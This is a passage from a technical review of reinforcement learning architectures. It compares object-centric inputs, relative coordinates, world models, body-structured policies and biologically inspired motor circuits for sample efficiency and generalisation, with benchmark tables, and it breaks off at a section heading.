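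Earlier object-based world models also needed preparation that is easy to overlook. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, list four that needed many episodes of random exploration, two that relied on supervised learning, and one that began with pretraining on outside data. The comparisons are still useful, since a pretrained slot network can serve several tasks. But if it serves only one, the data used to prepare it should count toward that task's total.

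### When pretrained slots help

Yoon and colleagues compared pretrained slots with ordinary convolutional networks, grids of image patches, and networks that compress the whole picture into one vector. All the agents learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. A transformer, a network built from self-attention blocks, combined the slots or patches. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

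In the easiest task, the agent had to reach a blue square without touching other shapes. Every agent succeeded more than 80% of the time except those that used a pretrained single-vector representation, so slots helped little. In a harder task, the agent had to push the square into a corner past other objects. SLATE, a slot network with a transformer decoder, and an ordinary convolutional network both succeeded about 80% of the time, but the convolutional network needed fewer steps and no pretraining. The other slot networks failed.

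Slots helped a lot when the agent had to find the odd one out. In one version of the task, the target was the only object without a duplicate, and in another it was the only one with a certain colour or shape. SLATE solved both about 98% of the time, about as often as an agent given the objects' true properties. It also learned faster than the networks without pretraining. Agents with image patches stayed near 20%, even though they also used a transformer.

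Zambaldi and colleagues' relational agent succeeded in Box-World with this kind of patch input. But a Box-World key is a single pixel, while the shapes here are about 10 pixels wide. One shape can span two patches, and two shapes can fall in the same patch, so patches may have been the wrong units to compare. Training here also lasted only 2 million steps, compared with hundreds of millions for Box-World.

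Even with slots, a network must learn how objects relate to one another, and a transformer made that much easier. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the transformer on top of SLATE with a simple fully connected network, success fell only from 98.5% to 90% in reaching the blue square, but from 79% to 3% in the pushing task and from 98% to 24% and 23% in the two odd-one-out tasks.

To test generalisation, Yoon and colleagues changed the number, colour or shape of the objects without retraining. The slot agents mostly kept their performance when the number of objects changed, although success in the pushing task was low from the start. New colours hurt every successful agent in the odd-one-out tasks. New shapes had a similar effect, as the results for finding the object without a duplicate show:

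| Input to the agent | Familiar shapes | One new shape | Two new shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True object properties | 93% | 37% | 21% |
| SLATE slots | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| Large slot-attention network | 93% | 82% | 57% |
| Object features learned from reward | 50% | 49% | 53% |
| Image patches learned from reward | 21% | 24% | 24% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 21% | 21% | 25% |

Among the agents that had solved the task, the one with perfect information transferred worst. Its input gave each shape an arbitrary number, so a new shape was a number it had never seen. A slot instead describes appearance, so a new shape, such as a star, may still resemble a familiar one. Performance hardly changed for the agent with object features learned from reward, probably because it had been using only colour.

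In the robot task, a finger had to touch a blue block before any other. SLATE sometimes split several objects between slots and didn't capture the finger accurately, but the agent using it still learned faster than the convolutional agent and succeeded more often. Slots can therefore be useful even when they are imperfect, at least in a scene with a few coloured blocks.

### Hiding the background

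Another approach keeps the image but masks everything except the objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tested several such masks on Atari games. Object masks keep the objects' original appearance, binary masks show them as white boxes, and planes put each type of object in a separate image layer. The agents all used the PPO learning algorithm and trained for 40 million frames with three seeds. On the standard games, agents that saw masked images scored as well as or better than agents that saw the full screen.

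| Game | Full screen | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, opponent stops while the ball approaches the agent | −4.4 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 7,188 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 7,954 |
| River Raid, changed river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 | 2,932 |

The opponent in Pong normally moves with the ball, so an agent can score well by watching the opponent's paddle. This shortcut failed when the opponent stopped moving. The score of an agent given a numerical list of objects fell from 21 to −21, a total defeat, while agents given object masks did much better. Blüml and colleagues think masks help because they preserve the spatial layout. A convolutional network relates nearby things more easily than distant ones, and the ball is close to the agent's own paddle when they collide.

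In River Raid, the masks hid the riverbanks, but the agents still learned where to fly by playing the same river repeatedly. When the river changed, their scores fell by about two thirds, while the full-screen agent's score fell by 15%. A designer who removes "irrelevant" background has to know what is irrelevant in every version of the task, not only the training version.

Across the games, masks protected agents mainly against changes in appearance. Changes in how objects behaved, such as different traffic in Freeway, still caused large losses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports the same pattern for a wider range of object inputs. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, that adding object layers to the ordinary pixels improved both robustness and sample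 efficiency over pixels alone. Keeping the pixels also preserves details, such as the riverbanks, that object inputs alone can lose.

### A robot that copies demonstrations

Chapin and colleagues used imitation learning to test slots on a simulated robot arm. The experiment tests whether slots help a policy work in unfamiliar scenes. It can't show how many environment steps they save a reinforcement learning agent, because the policy learned by copying 2,000 expert demonstrations per task, without reward or exploration.

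The experiments compared SAVi, a slot network for video, with R3M, a network pretrained for robotics, and DINO, a general image network. R3M and DINO describe the whole image without dividing it into objects. The table gives success rates over 300 attempts.

| Scene | Pushing: R3M | Pushing: SAVi | Picking up and placing: SAVi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 88% | 69% | 56% |
| New colours for other objects | 26% | 55% | 44% |
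| New background colours | 70% | 60% | 48% |
| New sizes for other objects | 76% | 56% | 51% |

DINO failed at both tasks. R3M was better than SAVi at pushing in familiar scenes, but it lost most of its success when other objects had new colours. Slots clearly protected against that change but not against new object sizes, which reduced SAVi's success slightly more than R3M's. In the second task, R3M could usually grasp the cube but never put it in the right place. Every policy failed at a third task, dropping a cube into a bin.

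SAVi was trained on footage from these same tasks, while R3M and DINO were trained on other images and kept frozen. SAVi's success at picking up the cube may therefore be due partly to its training data as well as to its slots. On the other hand, SAVi was about 25 times smaller.

### Positions relative to the player

The cleanest way to test object inputs is to give agents the objects directly, so they don't have to find them. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) did this in 13 Atari games, using OCAtari to provide the true type, position and speed of each object. It compared a convolutional network that took pixels as input with two networks that took objects, a simple fully connected one and a transformer. The agents trained for 10 million steps with five seeds.

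Both object agents did worse than the pixel agent when positions were measured from the corner of the screen. The transformer had a human-normalised IQM of 0.54, against 0.69 for the pixel agent. Derstroff and colleagues then measured every position and speed relative to an anchor, usually the character that the agent controls. They call the transformer with this change ORBiT. It scored 1.10, about human level.

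| Network | Input | Score (95% interval) | Loss when the screen shifts | Loss on altered games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Pixels | 0.69 (0.66–0.72) | 88% | 7% |
| Simple | Screen positions | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple | Relative positions | 0.77 (0.71–0.84) | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer | Screen positions | 0.54 (0.51–0.58) | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer | Relative positions | 1.10 (1.04–1.16) | 1% | 4% |

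In Asterix, the player collects objects such as cauldrons. Suppose the player is at (10, 40) and a cauldron at (15, 40). Later, the player is at (60, 90) and a cauldron at (65, 90). The right move is the same, but the screen positions have no numbers in common, so the network has to learn the response again for each part of the screen. The relative position is (5, 0) both times. In general, an object at position p becomes

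$$\Delta p=R\,(p-p_{\text{anchor}})$$

where R turns the scene to match the direction the anchor faces. In Atari there is no turning, and the formula is a plain subtraction. It adds no weights to the network and loses no information about how objects relate, since the difference between two relative positions equals the difference between the original ones. It does lose the anchor's own place on the screen, unless a fixed object in the list reveals it.

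Having the objects didn't help by itself because a list of screen positions saves the network from having to find objects but gives up convolution's reuse of the same weights across the screen. Relative positions restore that reuse. Screen positions may have hurt the transformer more than the simple network because the transformer first processes each object separately, whereas the simple network receives all the coordinates at once and can learn to subtract them in its first layer.

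Results varied widely between games. The pixel agent had a higher mean score than ORBiT in eight of the 13 games, though some gaps were small. ORBiT was ahead in Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis, sometimes by a wide margin. In Asterix it averaged 213,542 points, against 10,848 for the transformer with screen positions and 2,800 for the pixel agent. In Pong, relative positions reduced the transformer's score from 18 to 13, perhaps because the paddle's place on the screen matters there.

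### Shifted screens and altered games

Shifting the screen moves every object by the same amount and leaves their relative positions unchanged, so the small losses with object inputs, 1% and 5%, come from chance variation between test games. The pixel agent lost 88% because the fully connected layers after its convolutions still depended on position.

Derstroff and colleagues also shuffled the order of the object list. The transformers were unaffected, while the simple network lost 85 to 93% of its performance whether or not it used relative positions. Relative coordinates and insensitivity to object order are therefore separate priors.

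The agents played versions of ten games with altered rules or layouts, without being retrained. ORBiT lost 4% of its score, the pixel agent lost 7%, and the transformer with screen positions lost 30%. Relative positions did more here to fix a weakness of the object agents than to improve on pixels. Despite its small overall loss, ORBiT still failed in some cases. When Ms. Pac-Man started on a different level, ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214, and the pixel agent's fell from 3,907 to 466.

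### The choice of anchor

The researchers examined the anchor further with a game of tag, in which the agent chases one target in a square arena while five distractors move around. Everything has a direction of travel, so the input also rotates with the agent. After 3 million training steps, ORBiT caught the target 22.4 times in 500 steps, compared with 1.8 times for the transformer with absolute positions. Relative coordinates raised the simple network's catches from 5.6 to 21.6, so the coordinates, not the transformer, accounted for nearly all the gain. ORBiT made between 21.9 and 22.5 catches with zero to ten distractors.

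| Anchor for ORBiT | Catches in 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| One of the distractors | 0.7 |

Measuring positions from the fixed landmark also leaves the input unchanged when the whole scene shifts, yet the agent hardly caught anything, so this invariance alone can't explain the benefit of measuring from the player. A symmetry saves data only if it merges situations that the agent meets. Subtracting the player's position makes situations from all over the arena look alike, because the player keeps moving. The landmark never moves within the arena, so subtracting its position only subtracts a constant.

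The result was even more lopsided in a simulated table-football game. The agent controls four rods with eleven figures, so Derstroff and colleagues used the ball as the anchor. Of the 50,000 goals in play against ORBiT, the transformer with absolute positions scored 73 and a simple network scored 330. All three had trained for about 6.6 billion steps, so this is evidence that ORBiT reaches a better final policy, not that it learns from little data.

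A person has to choose the anchor for each game, and the experiments assume perfect object detection. Derstroff and colleagues do not establish how much of the gain would remain if the detector made mistakes.

### World models made of objects

The agents described so far learn only from real experience. An agent with a world model can also train on sequences the model generates, which use no environment steps. DreamerV3, a leading agent of this kind, compresses the whole scene into one description. An object-centric world model instead predicts each object separately and also predicts how objects affect one another.

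Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent, STICA, divides each image into five slots plus a fixed background. A transformer predicts how the slots will change, and two more transformers choose actions and estimate values. STICA learns its slots during the task, without labels or pretraining, so the step count includes all its data. The table shows rewards after 100,000 steps in simulated tasks with a first-person view, averaged over three runs. STICA builds on TWM, a transformer world model that doesn't represent objects separately.

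| Task | TWM | DreamerV3 | STICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach a goal, few objects | 9.89 | 19.13 | 13.63 |
| Point robot, reach a goal, more objects | 8.87 | 13.64 | 13.64 |
| Point robot, press the right button, few objects | 2.79 | 4.01 | 11.52 |
| Point robot, press the right button, more objects | 0.23 | 4.16 | 5.97 |
| Car, reach a goal, few objects | 16.89 | 16.32 | 17.09 |
| Car, reach a goal, more objects | 17.25 | 15.30 | 18.27 |
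| Car, press the right button, few objects | 3.79 | 5.20 | 9.65 |
| Car, press the right button, more objects | 7.40 | 3.87 | 9.25 |
| Mean | 8.39 | 10.20 | 12.38 |

STICA's mean was 21% higher than DreamerV3's. Most of the advantage came from the button tasks, where the agent has to pick one button out of several and avoid moving obstacles. DreamerV3 was clearly better in the simplest task. The two were broadly similar in size, with about 35 million weights for STICA and 50 million for DreamerV3.

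STICA again came first on three of Yoon and colleagues' tasks. It pushed the block to its goal 33% of the time, against 16% for DreamerV3, and touched the right block with the robot finger 87% of the time, against 70% for DreamerV3. Nishimoto and Matsubara left out the odd-one-out tasks because they didn't suit STICA's way of selecting objects. Yoon and colleagues had found the largest gain from slots on those tasks.

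That selection turned out to matter more than the object-based predictions. A small network gives each slot k a score p between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the decision. The attention that the action pays to the slot is multiplied by p, and the attention between slots i and j by

$$p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Two relevant slots with scores of 0.9 keep 82% of their attention to each other. A relevant slot at 0.9 and an irrelevant one at 0.1 keep only 18%. The network then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

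Nishimoto and Matsubara removed STICA's components one at a time in two of the button tasks. An object-centric world model with TWM's original policy and value networks did only marginally better than TWM. Using transformers for the policy and values improved performance noticeably, separating out the background helped modestly, and the relevance scores helped a lot. STICA's lead is therefore little evidence for predicting objects separately when the policy cannot also use them.

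In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) found that an agent can predict well and still perform worse than DreamerV3. Their model, DLPWM, describes a scene as particles, each with a position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. It reconstructed images of a robot's workspace better than DreamerV3 by one measure of visual similarity and predicted the next 15 steps about as well, including for combinations of shape and colour that it hadn't trained on. But on a cube-lifting task, its policies earned less reward than DreamerV3's. They learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp it.

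The likely cause is that the policy received unreliable information about the object just when it needed to grasp it. Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 contacts between arm and object and found that the object's description began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was still only close. The evidence is limited, with only two seeds per agent, and the researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis. They propose giving the policy a running average of each object's description alongside the current one, which would smooth out brief disturbances without hiding real movement.

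## Experiments with controllers modelled on bodies and nervous systems

A robot's limbs affect one another much as the objects in a scene do, and the designer usually knows exactly how the limbs connect. An ordinary fully connected policy doesn't use this knowledge. Its input is a fixed-length list of sensor readings, so a policy trained on a robot with seven limbs can't run on the same robot with one limb missing. Some designers therefore build the layout of the body into the network, while others model the network on the nervous system of an animal that moves in a similar way.

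### One small network for every limb

A body-based policy gives each limb a copy of the same small network. Each copy receives information about its limb, such as type, speed, joint angle and position relative to the torso, and outputs a force for the joint. As with self-attention, the shared weights work for any number of limbs, and what the policy learns about one knee also applies to the others.

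The copies also have to coordinate. Wang, Liao and colleagues, in *NerveNet*, had them send messages along the joints. In each round, limb i combines the messages from the limbs attached to it, for instance by adding them up, and updates its own description h:

$$m_i=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\phi(h_j),\qquad h_i\leftarrow U(h_i,m_i)$$

Here N(i) is the set of limbs attached to limb i, and φ and U are small networks that all limbs share. After the last round, another shared network turns each limb's description into an action. Each round carries information across one joint, so in a walker with a torso, two thighs, two shins and two feet, information from the left foot takes six rounds to reach the right foot.

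*One Policy to Control Them All* (2020) introduced Shared Modular Policies (SMP), which replace the rounds of message passing with two sweeps. Messages run from the tips of the limbs to the torso and then back out, and each limb chooses its action during the second sweep. A limb sends a different message to each limb further out, so the left and right legs can receive different instructions. Training runs one episode with each body, then updates the shared weights on each body's experience in turn.

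### Removing the body graph

Both designs assume that messages should follow the joints. Kurin, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2020), in *My Body is a Cage*, tested this by keeping the limb networks and changing only the routes between them. They tried a star, in which every limb connects directly to one central limb, and a line, in which the limbs form a chain unrelated to the real body.

| Message routes | Effect in SMP | Effect in NerveNet |
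|---|---|---|
| Star instead of body | About the same | Marginally better |
| Line instead of body | Worse | About the same |
| Every limb to every other | Not possible in this design | Slower at the start |

They then dropped fixed routes. Their policy, AMORPHEUS, uses self-attention, so each limb gathers information directly from all the others. It learned faster than SMP and reached higher final performance, although it has only 202,389 weights to SMP's 694,410. SMP probably did worse because its messages lose information at every joint, where a small network has to compress everything it passes on into a list of fixed length. Walking also depends on coordination between distant limbs, such as the two feet.

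The experiment counts only against the assumption that limbs should communicate mainly with their neighbours. Like a convolution, NerveNet and SMP combine weight sharing with locality, while AMORPHEUS keeps the weight sharing but gives up the locality. Each limb's input to AMORPHEUS still included its type and its position relative to the torso, which is enough to tell a left leg from a right one, so the experiment doesn't show that knowledge of the body is useless. It used three seeds per setting, but the pattern appeared in two different message-passing designs.

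### Adding the body back to attention

If the trouble with the body graph is that it blocks communication, a network might use the graph as information and leave the communication open. Luo, Yao and Xiao (2025), in *GCNT*, built such a policy. Before attention begins, each limb's description takes in the types of the limbs around it, along with a summary of the whole body's layout. The number of joints between two limbs, D, then adjusts how strongly they attend to each other:

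$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+R(D_{ij})$$

The function R is learned, so training can give nearby limbs more weight or leave R flat if distance does not matter.

Luo and colleagues trained GCNT on groups of simulated walkers, cheetahs and humanoids, many with missing limbs, and on a mixed set of 32 bodies. GCNT learned faster than the three methods it was compared with and reached higher final returns on all four sets. It has only about 4,200 more weights than AMORPHEUS, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain its advantage. The next table shows mean returns, without further training, on seven bodies that the policies had never controlled. SWAT is an earlier attention policy that also receives information about the body's layout.

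| Unseen body | GCNT | SWAT | AMORPHEUS | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 3 limbs | 171 | 417 | 651 | 142 |
| Walker, 6 limbs | 2,933 | 935 | 1,463 | 1,424 |
| Humanoid, 7 limbs | 3,509 | 2,464 | 883 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid, 8 limbs | 3,332 | 958 | 1,598 | 304 |
| Cheetah, 3 limbs | 96 | −157 | 87 | 211 |
| Cheetah, 5 limbs | 2,440 | 986 | 2,245 | 2,149 |
| Cheetah, 6 limbs | 4,780 | 3,252 | 4,322 | 4,726 |

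GCNT came first on five of the seven bodies and averaged 2,466, compared with 1,607 for AMORPHEUS. Its lead is largest on the two humanoids, but these are mirror images of humanoids in the training set. One, for example, is missing its left leg instead of its right, which makes it a milder test than a truly new body. On the cheetahs, the old message-passing design did nearly as well as GCNT or better.

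SWAT averaged 1,265, less than AMORPHEUS, so information about the body can also lower performance. Luo and colleagues attribute this to how SWAT numbers limbs. It numbers every limb along one branch of the body before starting the next, so removing or swapping an arm changes the numbers of later limbs. A thigh that is limb 2 on one robot may be limb 3 on another, and a policy that relies on the number then treats the same thigh differently.

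On UNIMAL, a benchmark with 100 computer-generated bodies, GCNT and the other shared policies trained for 100 million steps in total, or about 1 million per body. All of them learned more efficiently than separate networks trained for 1 million steps each. This is the clearest saving from sharing one policy across bodies, since experience per body was equal. GCNT also transferred best to 400 robots with altered masses, joint ranges and other physical properties. GET-Zero (2024), a related design by Patel and Song, also uses the body's connections to bias attention.

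### Reading the body as a sequence

*RecMorph* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the branch-by-branch order that Luo and colleagues had criticised in GCNT, although all three of them also worked on the new paper. RecMorph lists the limbs in that order and runs a recurrent network along the list in both directions. At each limb, the network combines that limb's description with information carried over from the previous ones. This takes less computation than comparing every pair of limbs.

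After 100 million steps on the 100 UNIMAL bodies, RecMorph had the highest mean return in all five tasks. Its lead over the best competing method was 4.9% on flat ground, 9.1% among obstacles, 15.1% on varied terrain, 23.7% in exploration and 48.1% on a slope. These margins slightly overstate RecMorph's advantage because each uses the best of its three versions for that task, and the best version varied by task.

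Much of the gain has little to do with bodies. Rao and colleagues started from a plain recurrent network with the same limb order and added RecMorph's other components one by one:

| Network | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 2,189 |
| The same, enlarged to RecMorph's size | 2,785 |
| Plain network with shortcut connections | 3,577 |
| With shortcuts and normalisation | 4,028 |
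| Full RecMorph | 4,367 |

The last component lets each limb scale the information it receives. None of the three additions encodes anything about how limbs connect. The order also matters, as a random order slowed learning compared with one derived from the body.

But the body doesn't completely determine the order. A list can start with the left leg or the right, and either order describes the robot equally well. When Rao and colleagues reordered such branches after training, return fell by 61% and 64% in two runs. The policy had learned to depend on an arbitrary order, as Luo and colleagues had warned. Shuffling the branches between training episodes reduced the drop to between 4% and 7%.

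Rao and colleagues also extended the question raised by AMORPHEUS by removing the fixed attributes that describe where each limb attaches and how it is oriented. Two attention-based controllers, MetaMorph and ModuMorph, did not consistently perform worse, probably because the input still included the limbs' current positions. RecMorph's performance hardly changed on flat ground but dropped more on the other tasks, especially the slope.

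A harder test used simulations of four commercial four-legged robots, which had to follow a commanded speed. Each shared design used one policy trained for all four robots, while the baseline used a separate fully connected network trained for each.

| Controller | Speed error (m/s) | Falls, normal friction | Falls, low friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecMorph | 0.16 | 7% | 77% |
| Separate networks | 0.28 | 17% | 28% |
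| ModuMorph | 0.65 | 43% | 50% |
| MetaMorph | 0.78 | 34% | 36% |
| GCNT | 1.17 | over 99% | over 99% |

The speed errors are for normal friction. RecMorph's fall rate varied widely between its four seeds, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. All the policies had trained on these robots, so the test measures how well each design lets one policy control several robots, not whether the policy transfers to a new body. GCNT had done well on UNIMAL, so its collapse here is still a warning that good benchmark results may not carry over to other tests. RecMorph's advantage disappeared on slippery ground, where it fell far more often than the separate networks.

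In zero-shot tests on UNIMAL, RecMorph outperformed the other methods when the physical properties of the bodies changed and when the layout of the limbs was new. It also outperformed them on bodies with up to 30 limbs, but in that test it had trained on the large bodies. A separately trained RecMorph policy controlled two physical robots, a Go1 and a Go2, through 40 trials of 15 seconds without a fall.

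### A worm's swimming circuit

A body graph specifies which limbs can exchange information, but the network still has to learn how to move. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control*, Bhattasali, Zador and Engel (2022) built in much of the movement too by copying the circuit that makes the roundworm *C. elegans* swim. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all their connections.

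The worm swims by passing a bend down its body. Neurons in each segment sense which way the segment in front is bending. They excite the muscle on the same side and, through other neurons, inhibit the muscle on the opposite side. Bhattasali and colleagues applied this to Swimmer, a simulated chain of six links and five joints. Let u and v be the bend of the previous joint towards the upper and lower side, at least one of which is always zero. At full speed, and leaving out a cap on muscle strength, the next joint obeys

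$$b_u=f(w_1u),\quad b_v=f(w_1v),\qquad m_u=f(w_2b_u-w_3b_v),\quad m_v=f(w_2b_v-w_3b_u)$$

The b's are the sensing neurons, and the m's are the muscles. The function f replaces negative numbers with zero. The joint's acceleration is m_u − m_v. All weights start at 1, and training can change their size but not their sign.

If the previous joint bends upwards by 0.5, the upper muscle gets 0.5, the lower muscle gets f(−0.5) = 0, and the next joint accelerates upwards by 0.5. If the inhibiting connection had the wrong sign, both muscles would get 0.5 and cancel out, and the wave would stop there. The first joint has no joint in front of it, so an oscillator drives it with pulses that alternate between the two sides.

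Every joint and both sides share the same weights, so the circuit has only four trainable weights, compared with 73,226 in the standard network. Over ten seeds, the circuit swam well before any training and improved with much less data than the standard network. Its final reward was slightly lower, at roughly 890 compared with 930, based on converting the paper's figures for reward per weight. Bhattasali and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuit's wide, worm-like strokes, which turn the head away from the direction of travel.

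To control a longer or shorter body, a designer only has to add or remove copies of the joint circuit. A circuit trained on a five-joint body also robustly controlled swimmers with a wide range of other joint counts, and it did better on longer bodies. The standard network can't run on these bodies because it has a fixed number of inputs, so the two can't be compared on them.

### From swimming to four legs

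*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Unlike a swimmer that moves in a plane, this robot can fall over. The controller is modelled on circuits in the mammalian spinal cord. Biologists have no complete wiring diagram for these circuits, so the model represents whole populations of neurons and learns some of the connections.

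Each leg has one unit that bends it and one that extends it. The bending unit fires in bursts without any outside input, and the two inhibit each other, so the leg swings back and forth. Connections between the legs determine the gait by making the legs move together or alternate. The researchers tuned this rhythm module by hand and froze it. Training adjusted only two simple layers, one that feeds sensor readings into the rhythm and one that turns the rhythm into joint positions.

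The robot had to walk at 0.5 metres per second or run at 1.0, on flat or bumpy ground. In the bumpy running task, the circuit reached its final level about 8 million steps before the standard network. On flat ground its final reward was slightly lower. These are averages over ten seeds.

The saving of 8 million steps might be quite different with a learning algorithm that needs less data. Both networks were trained with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and shift towards those that earn more reward. On the swimming task, this method needed roughly ten times as much data as ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms.

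Without retraining, the circuit did at least as well as the standard network, and often better, on rougher ground and when the robot's mass or motor settings changed. The difference was largest on a physical robot, where the standard network fell immediately in every trial and the circuit walked in most of them. Engineers usually prepare a policy for real hardware by varying the simulated physics during training, but neither network had much of this preparation. The result shows that the circuit needs less of it, though a standard network with more preparation might also have walked.

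### Fewer weights, a head start or the biology

Both studies shrank the standard network to test whether having few weights to adjust was enough to explain fast learning, and in both the smaller network did worse. On the swimming task, a standard network with 74 weights ended with a reward of only about 450. The four-legged circuit used 92 weights, compared with 79,372 in the standard network, and smaller standard networks of various sizes learned more slowly and finished with lower rewards. The figure of 92 appears to cover only the two trained layers, which leaves out the knowledge built into the hand-tuned rhythm module.

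The circuits also produce a useful movement before any training. To separate this head start from their other advantages, Bhattasali and colleagues gave the swimming circuit weights of random size but with the correct signs. It began with a much lower reward but still learned the task. When they randomized the signs and let training change them, the circuit didn't learn the task within the allotted time with any of the algorithms they used. Sharing weights between joints made only a small difference.

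Another test limits how strongly this result supports the biology. The swimming circuit is equivalent to a small fully connected network with most of its connections missing. When the researchers restored those connections and dropped the sign rule, the network reached similar final performance. Correct signs therefore matter mainly because the circuit is so sparse. A single connection with the wrong sign can block the wave, which could take another route in a dense network.

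The hand-tuned rhythm may account for much of the four-legged robot's performance. On the physical robot, even the untrained circuit stayed upright and took tiny steps. Engineers can also supply a rhythm in other ways, such as a fixed leg trajectory that a network learns to adjust, but Bhattasali and colleagues compared their circuit only with a network that had no prior. Their results support building in a rhythm and a coordinated gait but can't show that the wiring of a mammal's spinal cord works better than a simpler oscillator.

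### What the rat adds

In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026) extended this line of work to a much more complex body, a simulated rat. The rat has 38 powered joint movements, and the circuit controls 31 of them, in the limbs and trunk. A single trained model can stand, walk, trot and bound. Although it was trained only at fixed speeds, it changes gait smoothly when the commanded speed rises during an episode. Earlier controllers for this body had produced natural movement only by imitating recordings of real rats.

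Standard networks earned similar or somewhat lower rewards on the same task, but with unnatural postures and gaits. In the four-legged study, three runs of the standard network also produced different gaits: one good walk, one limp and one shuffle along the floor, although the average reward looked fine. The reward allows many ways of moving, and the circuit restricts them to those with a regular gait. For a real machine, a regular gait can matter more than a small difference in reward.

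The study also shows how specific such a prior is to a body. The four-legged robot's circuit did far worse on the rat, even though the rat also has four legs. The rat's circuit needed extra layers for reflexes, for delays between the joints of a leg, and for the trunk.

The connection between circuit and body mattered too. In the best version, each joint has two opposing muscles that act like springs:

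$$\tau=a_1k_1(q_1-q)+a_2k_2(q_2-q)$$

Here τ is the turning force, q is the joint's position, a₁ and a₂ are the muscle activations, and each spring pulls towards its own resting position with stiffness k. Activating one muscle more than the other moves the joint, while activating both makes it stiffer. This version earned the most reward and followed the commanded speed most closely. When the same circuit set the forces directly, it earned the least reward and failed at high speeds, a difference that changing only the network would not have revealed.

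Some of the model's biological detail can be checked against animals. In mice, removing two types of spinal neuron that make the legs alternate leaves bounding as the only coordinated gait. Switching off the corresponding units in the trained model turned its trot into a bound. The exact strengths of the rhythm connections mattered much less, and trotting remained the dominant gait even after the researchers added large random errors to them.

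## Benchmark tests of general-purpose network designs

Any prior designed for one kind of task may do much worse on another, as when a spinal circuit that worked on a four-legged robot did far worse on a rat. Some researchers instead change the network in ways that assume nothing about bodies, objects or symmetries, and test it on many unrelated tasks. Most of these tasks involve continuous control, where the agent sets forces or joint positions. The usual baseline is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network with a few hidden layers.

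### Giving every layer the original input

Adding layers can make a reinforcement learning agent worse, even though it greatly improved image recognition. In *D2RL*, Sinha, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) trained SAC agents on a simulated four-legged walker and found that four-layer MLPs learned more slowly than two-layer ones. Eight layers also made training less stable. They attribute this to each layer receiving only the previous layer's output, which means later layers can't recover information that an earlier one has lost. D2RL therefore also feeds the original input to every hidden layer. With this change, four layers did better than two, and eight did only moderately worse than four.

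The next table shows their average scores over six control tasks, with five seeds each and a maximum score of 1,000. The residual network is about the same size as D2RL, but it adds each layer's input to that layer's output instead of supplying the original input again.

| Input | Steps | Plain | Residual | D2RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint readings | 100,000 | 586 | 641 | 670 |
| Joint readings | 500,000 | 912 | 920 | 929 |
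| Camera images | 100,000 | 560 | 393 | 683 |
| Camera images | 500,000 | 846 | 809 | 838 |

D2RL helped mainly early in training. With camera images, it scored 123 points higher than the plain network after 100,000 steps and slightly lower after 500,000. The plain network's image scores come from an earlier paper, so small gaps may reflect differences in set-up.

### SimBa's three parts

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *SimBa*, combined three components that were already common elsewhere in machine learning.

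The first is input normalisation. A robot's sensor readings can have very different ranges, and the largest numbers can dominate learning. SimBa tracks the mean μ and variance σ² of each reading during training and replaces the reading o with

$$\bar o=\frac{o-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Many programs normalise each observation when it arrives and store the result. As μ and σ change, the same observation then ends up in memory with different values. SimBa stores the raw readings and normalises them when it uses them, which worked better.

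Next come residual blocks. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its input:

$$x\leftarrow x+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x))$$

If the corrections are zero, x passes through all the blocks unchanged. The network can therefore stay close to a linear function and add complexity only where the task needs it.

Layer normalisation, the third component, subtracts the mean of a layer's features from each feature and divides the result by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 3, 5) and (100, 300, 500) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so features can't grow without limit. SimBa applies it inside each block and again before the output.

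### A preference for simple functions

Lee and colleagues attribute SimBa's performance to simplicity bias, the tendency of a network to settle on a simple function when many functions fit the data. To measure it, they take a network with random weights, feed it a grid of 300 × 300 points and treat the outputs as a grey image. A Fourier transform then splits the image into waves. If a_k is the strength of the waves with frequency k, the complexity of the function is

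$$c(f)=\frac{\sum_k k\,a_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

Suppose one network has strengths 6, 3 and 1 at frequencies 1, 2 and 5, and another has strengths 1, 3 and 6 at the same frequencies. Their complexities, c, are 1.7 and 3.7, so the first network's function is smoother. The simplicity score is the average of 1/c over 100 sets of random weights.

Lee and colleagues score the network before training because the trained function is difficult to measure when the agent's data keep changing. They rely on earlier findings that networks that start out simple tend to end up simple.

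### Gains across algorithms and tasks

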